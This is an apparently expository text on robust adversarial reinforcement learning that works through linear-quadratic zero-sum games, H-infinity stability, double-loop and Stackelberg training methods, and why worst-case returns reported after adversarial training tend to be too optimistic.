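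A gain is stabilising if it keeps the undisturbed system stable. Zhang and colleagues need a stronger property, robust stability, which also requires the system's H-infinity norm to be below 1. For a system that starts at rest, the norm is

$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\sup_{w\neq0}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t\big)}{\sum_t w_t^\top R_w w_t}}.$$

If the norm is below 1, every disturbance costs the adversary more than it costs the agent. With a one-dimensional state the formula becomes

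$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\frac{|C|\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1-|A-BK|\big)}.$$

The denominator reflects how disturbances accumulate. If $A-BK$ is positive, the most damaging disturbance is constant and drives the state towards $|Cw|/(1-|A-BK|)$. If $A-BK$ is negative, the state changes sign at each step, and the most damaging disturbance changes sign too.

Here are the values for five gains, with costs for $x_0=1$. The worst-case cost already has the adversary's payment subtracted.

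| Gain $K$ | $A-BK$ | H-infinity norm | Cost without disturbance | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 36.7 | unbounded |
| −5.20 (best without disturbance) | 0.36 | 0.86 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| −6 (lowest norm) | 0 | 0.63 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

All gains between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilise the system, but only those between −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stable. Gains weaker than −4.95 let the effects of steady disturbances build up, and gains stronger than −6.66 overshoot.

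The norm also bounds how much model error a controller can tolerate. If the real $B$ is −0.35 instead of −0.45, the control is 22 percent weaker than the designer thinks, which has the same effect as a disturbance with $|w|=0.67\,|u|$. By the small gain theorem, a robustly stable gain tolerates any feedback error with $|w|\le0.69\sqrt{x^2+u^2}$, which covers this case. With the equilibrium gain, the state of the real system shrinks to 0.78 of its size at each step. With $K=-4.6$, which looked safe on the nominal model, the state grows by a factor of 1.09 per step and diverges.

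### Two ways for the loop to fail

Suppose the agent starts at $K=-4.6$ and the adversary trains first, starting from $L=0$. The cost that the adversary wants to raise is

$$P=\frac{22.16-2.07L^2}{1-(0.63+0.15L)^2}.$$

The system reaches the edge of stability at $L=2.47$, where, for each unit of $x^2$, the adversary incurs a penalty of 12.6 and adds 22.2 to the agent's loss. The adversary makes a net gain at every step while the state hardly shrinks, so its total gain grows without bound as $L$ approaches the edge, and the inner problem has no solution. The ratio of 22.2 to 12.6 is the square of the norm, which is 1.33, so in one dimension the adversary can make this net gain exactly when the norm is above 1.

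Zhang and colleagues ran this phase with the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient by how large the state gets during a run. Even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, the adversary moved straight towards instability. RARL keeps returns finite with a force cap and finite episodes. Its comparable failure would be an adversary that wins every episode, similar to the one that kept knocking over the walker in the runs that motivated RACER.

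A robustly stable start is not enough. From $K=-6.6$, the adversary's best response exists and is $L=-2.5606$. But in the next phase the agent trains against this frozen $L$, and its cost becomes

$$P=\frac{K^2-12.6}{1-(2.316+0.45K)^2}.$$

The 12.6 in the numerator is the adversary's penalty minus the agent's fixed penalty of 1 on the state. The adversary's penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost. If $K^2$ is below 12.6, it exceeds the agent's own penalties at each step, so the agent gains by keeping the state large so that this continues. The agent's cost falls without bound as $K$ approaches −2.92, the stability limit against this adversary.

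The frozen push worsens the controller's overshoot at $K=-6.6$, but at $K=-3$, where the controller is too weak, it helps to hold the state back. The agent has learned to rely on this push, which any new adversary would remove. At $K=-3$ the state shrinks by 3 percent per step with the push and grows by 35 percent per step without it.

The training curve would look excellent for most of this phase:

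| Agent's gain $K$ | Cost against the frozen adversary | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| −6 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 4.6 | unbounded |
| −3.2 | −10.1 | unbounded |

The experiment used a step size of 0.005 and 100 updates per phase. At that step size, the agent passes the equilibrium gain after about 10 updates, leaves the robustly stable range after about 20, and reaches the edge of stability after about 70. Smaller steps only delay this. The cycling in the matching game keeps returning to the same policies, whereas this phase ends with a system that can't produce any more useful training data.

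### An agent that moves one step at a time

The double-loop method of Zhang and colleagues avoids the second failure by letting the adversary respond fully before each agent update:

1. For the current $K$, run natural-gradient ascent on $L$, starting from $L=0$, until it reaches the best response $L(K)$.
2. Take one natural-gradient step on the agent's gain,
$$K'=K-\eta\,\nabla_K\mathcal{C}(K,L(K))\,\Sigma_{K,L(K)}^{-1},$$
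where $\mathcal{C}$ is the total cost, averaged over starting states, and $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $x_tx_t^\top$ over the run.
3. Repeat with the new gain.

If $K$ is robustly stable, the inner loop converges at a linear rate, meaning that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For the outer loop, let $P_K$ be the worst-case cost matrix of $K$ and define

$$\tilde P_K=P_K+P_KC\,(R_w-C^\top P_KC)^{-1}C^\top P_K.$$

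This matrix gives the cost of a state when the adversary still has one push to make before the agent acts. The theorem requires a robustly stable starting gain $K_0$ and a step size of

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{2\,\|R_u+B^\top\tilde P_{K_0}B\|}.$$

Under these conditions, every later gain is also robustly stable, and the gains converge to $K^*$ at a rate of $O(1/N)$ in the number of outer steps $N$. In the scalar example with $K_0=-6.6$, $\tilde P_{K_0}$ is 131 and the largest allowed step size is 0.018. The agent's gain then moves to −5.78, −5.66 and −5.59, and its worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0, 34.3 and 34.1. The optimal worst-case cost is 33.97.

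The step-size condition matters because the cost is a poor indicator of how close the agent is to the edge of the safe range. The worst-case cost approaches 64.7 at one end of the range and 48.4 at the other, and it is infinite just beyond either end. With $\eta=0.04$, about twice the limit, the first step would take the agent from −6.6 to −4.80, which is outside the range, so the next inner problem would have no solution.

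In higher dimensions, the direction of the step matters as well as its length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, analyse the same game over a fixed number of time steps. With a suitable step size, a natural gradient step lowers the worst-case cost from every starting state, which keeps the next gain in the safe set. An ordinary gradient step lowers only an average over starting states, so the next gain may fall outside that set. Their $O(1/N)$ bound applies to the squared size of the natural gradient, averaged over the run. Convergence is faster near the equilibrium.

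Earlier proofs for this game also used nested loops. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) put the adversary in the outer loop and projected its gain back onto a permitted set after each update. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removed the projection.

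### Updating both players in a single loop

Solving the inner problem at every step takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested schedules that need less. In their simulations, alternating single updates and simultaneous updates with the same step size for both players worked from a robustly stable start. From other starts, these schedules sometimes failed. Some runs with several adversary updates per agent update failed even from a robustly stable start, so more inner steps did not always make training safer. They had no theorem for any of these schedules and left open which starting points would work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that it is easy to construct games in which alternating and two-speed methods diverge, even with infinitesimal steps.

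A single loop has better guarantees without gradient steps. Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, update both players at once by policy iteration. The usual form of this method computes the cost matrix $P$ for the current pair of gains, then uses it to set both new gains. Wu and colleagues prove that their version, which works on the gains directly, produces the same sequence of policies and so has the same convergence guarantee under the same assumptions. They also caution that a solution of their equilibrium equation may not give a stable closed-loop system, as with the second root in the scalar example, so stability has to be checked.

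The discrete-time version of this idea works well on the scalar example. From $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, where the adversary has no best response, the first cost is 36.7. Solving the one-step game with that cost gives $K=-5.551$ and $L=0.892$, and the second round gives $K=-5.496$, almost exactly the equilibrium. The method works because neither player optimises fully against an opponent whose policy is held fixed. Each round also takes little computation, because the one-step minimax problem has a closed-form solution in the linear-quadratic game.

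### Repairing a bad starting gain

A designer who has only a stabilising gain can first make it robustly stable by lowering its H-infinity norm. Zhang and colleagues estimate the slope of the norm from its values at two nearby gains, then change the gain in small steps that reduce the norm. In the scalar example, with their step size of 0.007, the gain takes about 55 steps to move from −4.6 to −4.95, where the safe range begins. From there, simultaneous updates of both players converged to the equilibrium.

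In 2020 they had no proof that this repair works in general. The norm is not convex in $K$, and it can have kinks where no gradient exists. In the scalar example its minimum, at $K=-6$, is itself a kink. Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, proved that every Clarke stationary point of the problem is a global minimum. (Clarke stationarity extends the condition of a zero gradient to functions with kinks, by averaging the gradients around the point.)

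Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, added a bound on the number of norm evaluations needed. Their method starts from any stabilising gain and uses only these evaluations. With high probability, it gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible norm after a number of evaluations proportional to $\epsilon^{-3}$ and to the number of entries in $K$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses a change of variables that makes the problem convex. The bound requires exact evaluations, at least three entries in $K$ and disturbances that can push the state in every direction. It therefore doesn't cover the scalar example, where $K$ has only one entry and the norm falls towards $K=-6$ from both sides.

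The repair can succeed only if some gain has a norm below 1. In the scalar example, this requires $R_w$ to be above about 0.83. If the disturbance is penalized less than this, the game has no equilibrium, so no training method would help.

### Is robust stability a fair assumption?

One reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, thought the condition mainly made an awkward term in the analysis easy to handle, and that the paper had not rigorously proved the condition was necessary. The reviewer wanted an assumption on $A$, $B$ and $C$ instead, and still found the explanation unsatisfactory after Zhang, Hu and Başar responded.

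Later work mostly settles whether the condition is necessary, at least for the double loop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove, for the version with a fixed number of steps, that the adversary can drive the cost arbitrarily high whenever the agent's gain lies outside both the safe set and its boundary. A method that computes the adversary's best response therefore has to start from a gain for which a best response exists. But the condition isn't necessary for every method, since policy iteration reached the equilibrium from $K=-4.6$.

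The request for an assumption on $A$, $B$ and $C$ is harder to satisfy. Those matrices determine whether an equilibrium exists, but an assumption on them can't guarantee that a particular starting gain is safe. Someone training on an unknown system has to check the starting gain by measuring its norm, and the measurement will contain errors. Another reviewer pointed out that the guaranteed rate is slow and that the faster Gauss-Newton version needs a model of the system.

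### The same controller from risk aversion

The equilibrium gain also solves a problem that has no adversary. Replace $w_t$ by random Gaussian noise with unit variance, and let $S$ be the agent's total cost over a run. Risk-sensitive control minimises

$$2\gamma^2\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{S}{2\gamma^2}\Big)\Big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[S]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{4\gamma^2},$$

divided by the length of the run if the run never ends. The approximation holds for large $\gamma$. The exponential gives extra weight to runs with a high cost, and a smaller $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain that the optimal controller is the same as in the zero-sum game with $R_w=\gamma^2I$. In the scalar example, $\gamma$ is 1.44.

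A standard identity links the two problems. The risk-sensitive cost equals the maximum, over the noise distributions an adversary could choose, of the expected cost minus $2\gamma^2$ times the relative entropy between the chosen distribution and the original one. Shifting the mean of unit Gaussian noise by $w$ gives a relative entropy of $w^2/2$, so the penalty is $\gamma^2w^2$, the same as in the game. The adversary can also widen the noise, but this doesn't change the agent's best gain.

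Designers can therefore also choose $R_w$ according to how much they dislike variable costs, even if they don't expect an opponent. The exact match relies on linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, so it may not hold for simulated robots.

### Learning from samples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that training directly on the risk-sensitive cost, without an adversary, is difficult because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate, and the bias is hard to control with a fixed number of samples. They solve the equivalent game instead. To estimate a gradient, they add a small random change to the gains, run the system and weight the change by the resulting cost, which doesn't require knowing $A$, $B$ or $C$. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in the cost, their inner loop needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Noisy steps could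 move the agent's gains outside the safe set, so they also prove that the gains keep a fixed margin from its boundary.

In practice, the inner loop always stops a little short of the best response. Cui and colleagues prove that if the error at each step is small enough, the errors don't accumulate and their double-loop method still brings the agent near the optimal gain. The number of inner steps doesn't have to grow as training goes on. The method can learn from recorded data, but it still needs a starting gain whose norm is below the required level.

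Wu and colleagues learn the gains alone from a single batch of data. Most methods also estimate the cost matrix, which has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries for $n$ state variables. With ten state variables and two inputs for each player, leaving out the cost matrix removes 55 unknowns and leaves only the 40 gains. They also prove that the data can sometimes determine the gains without determining the cost matrix.

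Another approach is to estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$ first and then solve the game for the estimated system. However, the estimated game may have no stable equilibrium, even if the real one does. Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026), in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, handle this by moving from the last model that passed their checks towards the new estimate, and stopping before the game becomes unsolvable. They prove that the regret, the total cost minus the cost of equilibrium play, grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The method needs an initial model that passes the checks, and both players have to add exploratory noise to their actions. The regret bound concerns the cost against an adversary that is still learning, so low regret early in training doesn't mean that the agent's current gain is safe against the worst disturbance.

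## Does it help to treat the agent as the first mover?

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) picks a best response to it. The robust problem $\max_\pi\min_P R(\pi,P)$ already has this form, since an engineer fixes a policy and the real machine's kernel then determines the return. The problem doesn't require an equilibrium, so treating the agent as the leader gives training the right target even in games that have none. It also suggests a different gradient for the agent, which accounts for the adversary's reply. This gradient is harder to use than it looks. RRL-Stack, a robust training method built on it, also changes the adversary's objective, so the method no longer solves the robust problem.

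### When the order matters

Under strong duality, both orders of commitment give the same value, but the values can differ once the policy class is restricted. Suppose the agent in the matching game may only use deterministic policies. If the agent commits first, the adversary makes the chosen action fail, so the agent can guarantee only 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is still $p=0.732$, and the agent gets 0.845. Because these values differ, there is no equilibrium. A first-mover solution still exists, but it doesn't help the agent choose a policy here, because both deterministic policies guarantee 0 and are therefore optimal.

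Not every restriction on the agent's policies makes the order of play matter. If the agent may play action 1 with any probability between 0 and 0.6, both orders give 0.75. The order matters for deterministic policies because that class excludes mixtures of its own members. The set of policies that a neural network can represent usually excludes such mixtures too.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) shows that a first-mover solution always exists if the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. An equilibrium without randomisation may not exist, even for a payoff as simple as $\sin(x+y)$. Finding a first-mover solution is NP-hard in general, but it can be useful even in a game with no such equilibrium. In the earlier game with loss $(x-y)^2$, for example, it limits the agent's loss to ¼.

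Committing first to a policy is different from acting first within a step. An agent that commits to playing action 1 with probability 0.732 reveals that probability, but the adversary still doesn't see which action the agent draws. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *MAGICS* that a Stackelberg equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from one in which a player leads at every step.

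If a designer makes the adversary the leader instead, training solves $\min_\nu\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu)$. The value of this problem is an upper bound on what the agent can guarantee, and the bound can be loose. In the matching game with deterministic policies, it is 0.845, but the agent can guarantee only 0. The trained policy is also only a best response to one adversary, so its worst-case return can be zero even when strong duality holds, as with "always action 1". This is less of a risk in the linear-quadratic game, because the agent has only one best response to the adversary's equilibrium gain.

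### The leader's gradient

Let $\theta$ be the agent's parameters and $\psi$ the adversary's. The agent maximises its return $J(\theta,\psi)$, and the adversary maximises some objective $G(\theta,\psi)$, which is $-J$ in a zero-sum game. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, derive the leader's gradient as follows:

1. If the adversary's best response $\psi=r(\theta)$ is not at the edge of its range, the adversary's gradient there is zero: $\nabla_\psi G(\theta,r(\theta))=0$.
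2. This gradient must stay zero as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives
$$\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}G+\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G\;r'(\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}G.$$
3. The agent's return is now $J(\theta,r(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives its total gradient:
$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta J-\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}G\,\big(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G\big)^{-1}\nabla_\psi J.$$

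The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which RARL's agent follows. The second, the response term, accounts for how a policy change shifts the adversary's best response and how that shift changes the agent's return.

In a zero-sum game, the response term is zero when the adversary is at its best response, because $\nabla_\psi J$ is zero there. The term matters only when the adversary is away from its best response, and $(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J)^{-1}\nabla_\psi J$ is then the correction that Newton's method would make to the adversary's parameters. The total gradient therefore approximates the agent's ordinary gradient at the adversary's best response.

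An example from Jin and colleagues, with the sign flipped, has the return $J=\theta^2-5\theta\psi+\psi^2$. The adversary's best response is $\psi=2.5\,\theta$, so the worst-case return is $-5.25\,\theta^2$ and the first-mover solution is $\theta=0$. But if training freezes the adversary at $\psi=0$, the return becomes $\theta^2$, and the agent's ordinary gradient, $2\theta$, leads it away from zero. Adding the response term, $-12.5\,\theta$, gives $-10.5\,\theta$, the slope of the worst-case return. For a quadratic return like this one, the correction is exact however far the adversary is from its best response.

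Making the adversary learn faster than the agent can have the same effect. In this example, ordinary gradient steps spiral outward if both players use the same step size, but small steps converge if the adversary's are larger than the agent's. More generally, Jin and colleagues show that when the adversary learns much faster, the stable end points of ordinary gradient training are local first-mover solutions, apart from degenerate cases. Fiez and colleagues prove a similar result for zero-sum games in which the agent follows the total gradient. Their method also has the agent learn more slowly than the adversary, and their guarantee applies only if training starts close enough to a solution.

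### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation requires the adversary to be near its optimum and away from the edge of its range, and the adversary's Hessian $\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G$ to be invertible. At a proper maximum of $G$, the Hessian is also negative definite, meaning $G$ curves downward in every direction.

The matching game violates these conditions. Suppose the agent plays action 1 with probability $x=0.8$. The adversary's best response is $p=0$, at the edge of its range, and it stays there if $x$ changes slightly. The true response term is therefore zero, and the worst-case return has a slope of $-2.78$, so following the gradient moves the agent back towards the robust optimum at $x=0.732$. Inserting the derivatives at $p=0$ into the formula gives $+2.78$ instead, which would move the agent away from the optimum. At $x=0.732$ the best response jumps from one end of the range to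 the other, so $r'(\theta)$ doesn't exist there. The formula can fail in the same way for an adversary with a capped force whenever its best move is to push at the cap.

The commuter's game with a nightly crew has a different problem. Its return is about $2.37+9.47\,ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how far the two players are from a fair coin. The second derivative in $b$ is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$. The commuter's gradient is then

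$$9.47\,b-\frac{89.7}{\lambda}\,a,$$

and the second term pulls $a$ towards the fair coin. With small enough steps the players now converge instead of spiralling outward. When $\lambda$ is large, the agent in effect anticipates one small gradient step by the adversary instead of a full best response. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the update becomes the ordinary policy gradient.

### Cost and measured benefit

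The Hessian of a policy with $n$ parameters has $n^2$ entries, or 25 million for a small network with 5,000 parameters. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids storing it by using conjugate gradients, which only need the product of the Hessian with a vector. Five rounds are enough, and each leader update takes about as much computation as 7.5 ordinary gradients. Training takes only about twice as long overall, because simulation takes up most of the time.

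Other methods change what they differentiate. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) differentiates through the few gradient steps its adversary actually takes, which requires two extra backward passes. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that measures how much the follower's action probabilities change. This matrix can't have the wrong sign, and the method also limits the size of each policy update. However, the method is for designing a robot's body and controller together, not for making a policy robust.

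Yang and colleagues tested the total gradient on the simulated Hopper with an adversary pushing its foot. They trained 20 pairs of players and let each pair play ten games. The agents trained as leaders averaged a return of 5,113.6. The paper gives two figures for the same algorithm without a leader, 1,601.6 in the main text and 3,333.0 in the appendix, so leading either roughly tripled the return or raised it by about 50 percent. They also tried a fast adversary instead of the total gradient. Using another learning algorithm, they gave the adversary ten times as many updates as the agent, and the average return rose only from 473.6 to 522.0.

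Yang and colleagues conclude that the total gradient creates a leader's advantage more effectively than a fast adversary does. In these games each hopper faced only its own training partner, so it could score well because that partner was weak. But the same pattern appeared under random pushes, where the total gradient raised the average return at least 2.2-fold and the fast adversary raised it by at most 14 percent. The two approaches also used different learning algorithms, so the difference may not come from the total gradient alone. Any equilibrium of a zero-sum game already gives the agent exactly what it could guarantee by committing first, so a gain from leading must come from the way the players learn.

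The same paper includes a fencing game between two robot arms, in which either the attacker or the protector led. Yang and colleagues trained ten attackers in each of seven settings, then tested them against a hand-designed protector. The five best attackers all came from settings in which the protector had not led, and the best two had been leaders. But most attackers in every setting settled on cautious strategies, so the advantage appeared in only a few runs.

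MAGICS makes a third network, the critic, the leader. The controller and the disturbance follow ordinary gradients, with the disturbance learning faster. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure converges if it starts close enough to a local solution and the learning rates differ enough. On a simulated pendulum, they tested controllers against the disturbance that MAGICS had trained:

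| Training method | Wins with A2C | Wins with soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| fast disturbance, ordinary critic | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| equal learning rates, ordinary critic | 59.6% | 61.25% |

The theory favours a fast disturbance, but speeding it up without changing the critic made the controller worse than the plain baseline. This experiment shows that speed alone isn't enough when the critic's estimates also have to keep up.

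### RRL-Stack

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, apply the leader's gradient directly to robust training. They argue that an adversary in a zero-sum game can make the task unsolvable, so that the agent learns nothing. Their method, RRL-Stack, therefore gives the adversary a different objective:

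$$G(\theta,\psi)=-\alpha\,J(\theta,\psi)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi).$$

Here $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return any policy could get against the adversary's strategy $\psi$. A second agent, the oracle, trains against the same adversary to estimate this value. The game is zero-sum when $\alpha=1$, while at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the adversary maximises the agent's regret, which is the gap between $V^*(\psi)$ and the agent's own return. An environment in which every policy fails has no regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. The method can tune $\alpha$ automatically during training.

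In each round, RRL-Stack runs the agent and the oracle against the adversary. It then updates the agent with the total gradient (including $\lambda I$), updates the adversary with an ordinary gradient, and trains the oracle further.

The first test was a motorway simulation in which the agent had to merge while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The zero-sum baseline gave the adversary three updates for each agent update. After about 20 iterations, its adversary had learned to block the lane every time, and the agent drove into the end of the ramp. The RRL-Stack agent learned to merge and immediately move to the far lane. Across aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10, it earned a clearly higher average return than either the zero-sum baseline or an agent trained without an adversary, and its results varied less between runs.

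The second test was LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. During training, the adversary could delay the agent's commands by 0 to 10 steps and change the delay at every step. During testing, the delay stayed fixed for the whole episode. The baselines included three versions of zero-sum training: one with equal numbers of agent and adversary updates, one with three adversary updates per agent update, and one with LOLA, an earlier method in which each player anticipates the other's next learning step. RRL-Stack did best at delays of 0 to 3 steps, and all methods did poorly beyond 4. Each result comes from five training runs, with 48 test episodes per run.

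Two further comparisons on LunarLander help separate the effects of the gradient and the objective. With $\alpha$ fixed at ½, the total gradient gave steadier training than ordinary gradients. When all agents were trained with the total gradient, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 gave robust agents, while 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones. Making the agent the leader in the zero-sum game ($\alpha=1$) was therefore not enough, and the gain in test returns depended on the new objective.

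### What the new objective gives up

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the adversary no longer looks for the agent's worst kernel. The matching game shows how much this can cost. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the adversary compares the agent's regret at the two ends of its range:

$$\text{at } p=0:\ \frac{2x}{2-x},\qquad\qquad \text{at } p=1:\ \frac{1-x}{1+x}.$$

The two are equal at $x=0.372$. Just above that value, the adversary chooses $p=0$, because the best possible return there is 2 and the agent misses out on more. The agent then earns 1.54, the most it can earn in this game. But its return at $p=1$ is only 0.54, while the robust optimum guarantees 0.845. A designer who trusted the training result would expect almost three times what the policy guarantees.

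Because the game is no longer zero-sum, $\nabla_\psi J$ generally isn't zero at the adversary's best response, so the response term remains in the leader's gradient. This term pushes the policy towards steering the adversary into easier environments. A real machine's friction doesn't react to the policy, so steering gains the agent nothing after training. Huang and colleagues prove that if the adversary always has a single best response, the leader's return is at least as high as in any equilibrium. If the extra return comes from steering, it doesn't make the policy more robust.

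Ties also matter, unlike in a zero-sum game, where all the adversary's best responses give the agent the same return. At exactly $x=0.372$, both ends of the range are best responses for the adversary, but the agent earns 1.54 at one and 0.54 at the other. Huang and colleagues use a pessimistic definition, which counts the lower return, so here no policy attains the best value, although policies just above 0.372 come arbitrarily close to it. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies such pessimistic leaders in continuous time and describes the theory for several followers as largely open.

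The matching game is an unfavourable case for RRL-Stack because every environment in it is solvable. The motorway suits the method better, because if the adversary can block the lane completely, every policy has the same worst-case return. Even a policy that drives into the end of the ramp is then robustly optimal. Since the robust objective can't distinguish between policies in that case, changing it is a sensible way to get a useful one. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee could instead remove the unsolvable environments from the reachable set and keep the game zero-sum. RRL-Stack's results are evidence that it performs well over the tested ranges of aggressiveness and delay, but not that it finds the robust optimum for everything its adversary can do.

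### Competitive mirror descent

*Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach* (Yu, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) also lets each player anticipate the other, but it keeps the zero-sum objective and has no leader. The adversary can react to the state or choose a fixed distribution over simulator parameters, and either player can have constraints.

They solve the game with competitive mirror descent, a method that Schäfer, Anandkumar and Owhadi introduced in *Competitive Mirror Descent* (2020). At each step it replaces the game with a local bilinear approximation, adds a penalty for long steps, and moves both players to the equilibrium of this small game. In the commuter's game, with the step size $s$ as before, the update is

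$$a'=a+s\,b',\qquad b'=b-s\,a'.$$

In competitive mirror descent, each player responds to the other's new position instead of the old one. The squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1+s^2$ per step. With $s=0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value, the same as for the extragradient method. With $s=1$, competitive mirror descent halves the squared distance at every step, while the extragradient method does not reduce it.

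The "mirror" part deals with constraints. A simple method takes a step and then projects the result back into the permitted set, but the players don't allow for the projection when they plan their steps. Mirror descent instead measures distance in a way that keeps every update inside the set. For constraints without a convenient distance of this kind, Yu and colleagues add a penalty for violations and let the adversary's opponent set its size.

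In the linear-quadratic test, the constraint requires $Q-L^\top R_wL$ to be positive definite, so the adversary's penalty at each step stays below the agent's penalty on the state. This prevents one of the failures in the scalar example, where the agent kept the state large because the adversary's penalties counted in its favor. But in that example the constraint also limits $L$ to between −0.69 and 0.69, which excludes the equilibrium value of 0.88. The constrained game has the same solution as the original game only if the original equilibrium satisfies the constraint.

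Yu and colleagues ran the test on a different system, with two state variables, and estimated the gradients from runs of 15 steps. They tried step sizes from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Projected gradient steps and a nested method both diverged at step sizes above $10^{-5}$, while competitive mirror descent stayed stable at larger step sizes and converged faster. They left high-dimensional control tasks for future work, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage extends to neural networks.

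## Why is the reported worst case often too optimistic?

After adversarial training, designers often report the policy's return against its training adversary as its worst-case return. That figure is too high unless the adversary found the most damaging disturbances, which training doesn't guarantee. Training also favors policies with a high reported figure, so it tends to produce policies that the adversary is bad at attacking.

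### Every attack gives an upper bound

For a fixed policy $\pi$ and any adversary strategy $\hat\nu$,

$$J(\pi,\hat\nu)\ \ge\ \min_\nu J(\pi,\nu),$$

because $\hat\nu$ is one of the strategies on the right. Each attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true worst-case return, and a better attack can only lower it. Littman's soccer policy, for example, looked strong until a new challenger trained against it. A successful attack proves that a policy is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is strong.

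### How small misses add up

Let $\hat v(s)$ be the policy's return from state $s$ against $\hat\nu$. To check the adversary's work at $s$, let it change its disturbance for one step and then go back to $\hat\nu$. Suppose that no such change lowers the value by more than $\delta$ at any state. In terms of the one-step Bellman expression, this means

$$\hat v(s)\ \le\ \min_P\,(T^{\pi,P}\hat v)(s)+\delta .$$

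Let $v(s)$ be the true worst-case value, and let $g$ be the largest gap between $\hat v$ and $v$ at any state. The future counts only with weight $\gamma$, so replacing $\hat v$ by $v$ on the right-hand side changes the minimum by at most $\gamma g$. That minimum is then $v(s)$ itself, because the game's reachable set is rectangular. So $\hat v(s)\le v(s)+\gamma g+\delta$ at every state, which gives $g\le\gamma g+\delta$ and therefore

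$$g\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an adversary that falls short of the worst case by $\delta=0.05$ per step can make the reported return too high by as much as 5. The error reaches 5 if, for example, each step gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and the adversary could lower that probability by 0.05 but never does. The reported return is then 50, but the true worst case is 45.

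*Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives a similar bound for a calculation that stops after $n$ rounds. A one-step error of $\xi$ grows to at most $\xi\gamma(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With the same numbers, this bound is 3.1 after 100 rounds and approaches 4.95 as $n$ increases.

To keep the total error below 1, the adversary's error must be no more than 0.01 per step. Solvers for small problems can be even stricter. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a tolerance of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/6$ in each of its two inner searches to get within $\varepsilon$ of the robust value, or about 0.0017 here. A binary search reaches that tolerance easily, but a neural-network adversary comes with no bound $\delta$ on its per-step error.

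The bound also requires the miss to be small at every state, including states the policy rarely visits. Suppose an adversary could nudge a walking robot onto a patch of ice and trip it there, but has never learned to trip it. The nudge then seems pointless, and a one-step check along the robot's usual path finds nothing wrong because the miss is on the ice, where the adversary has no experience.

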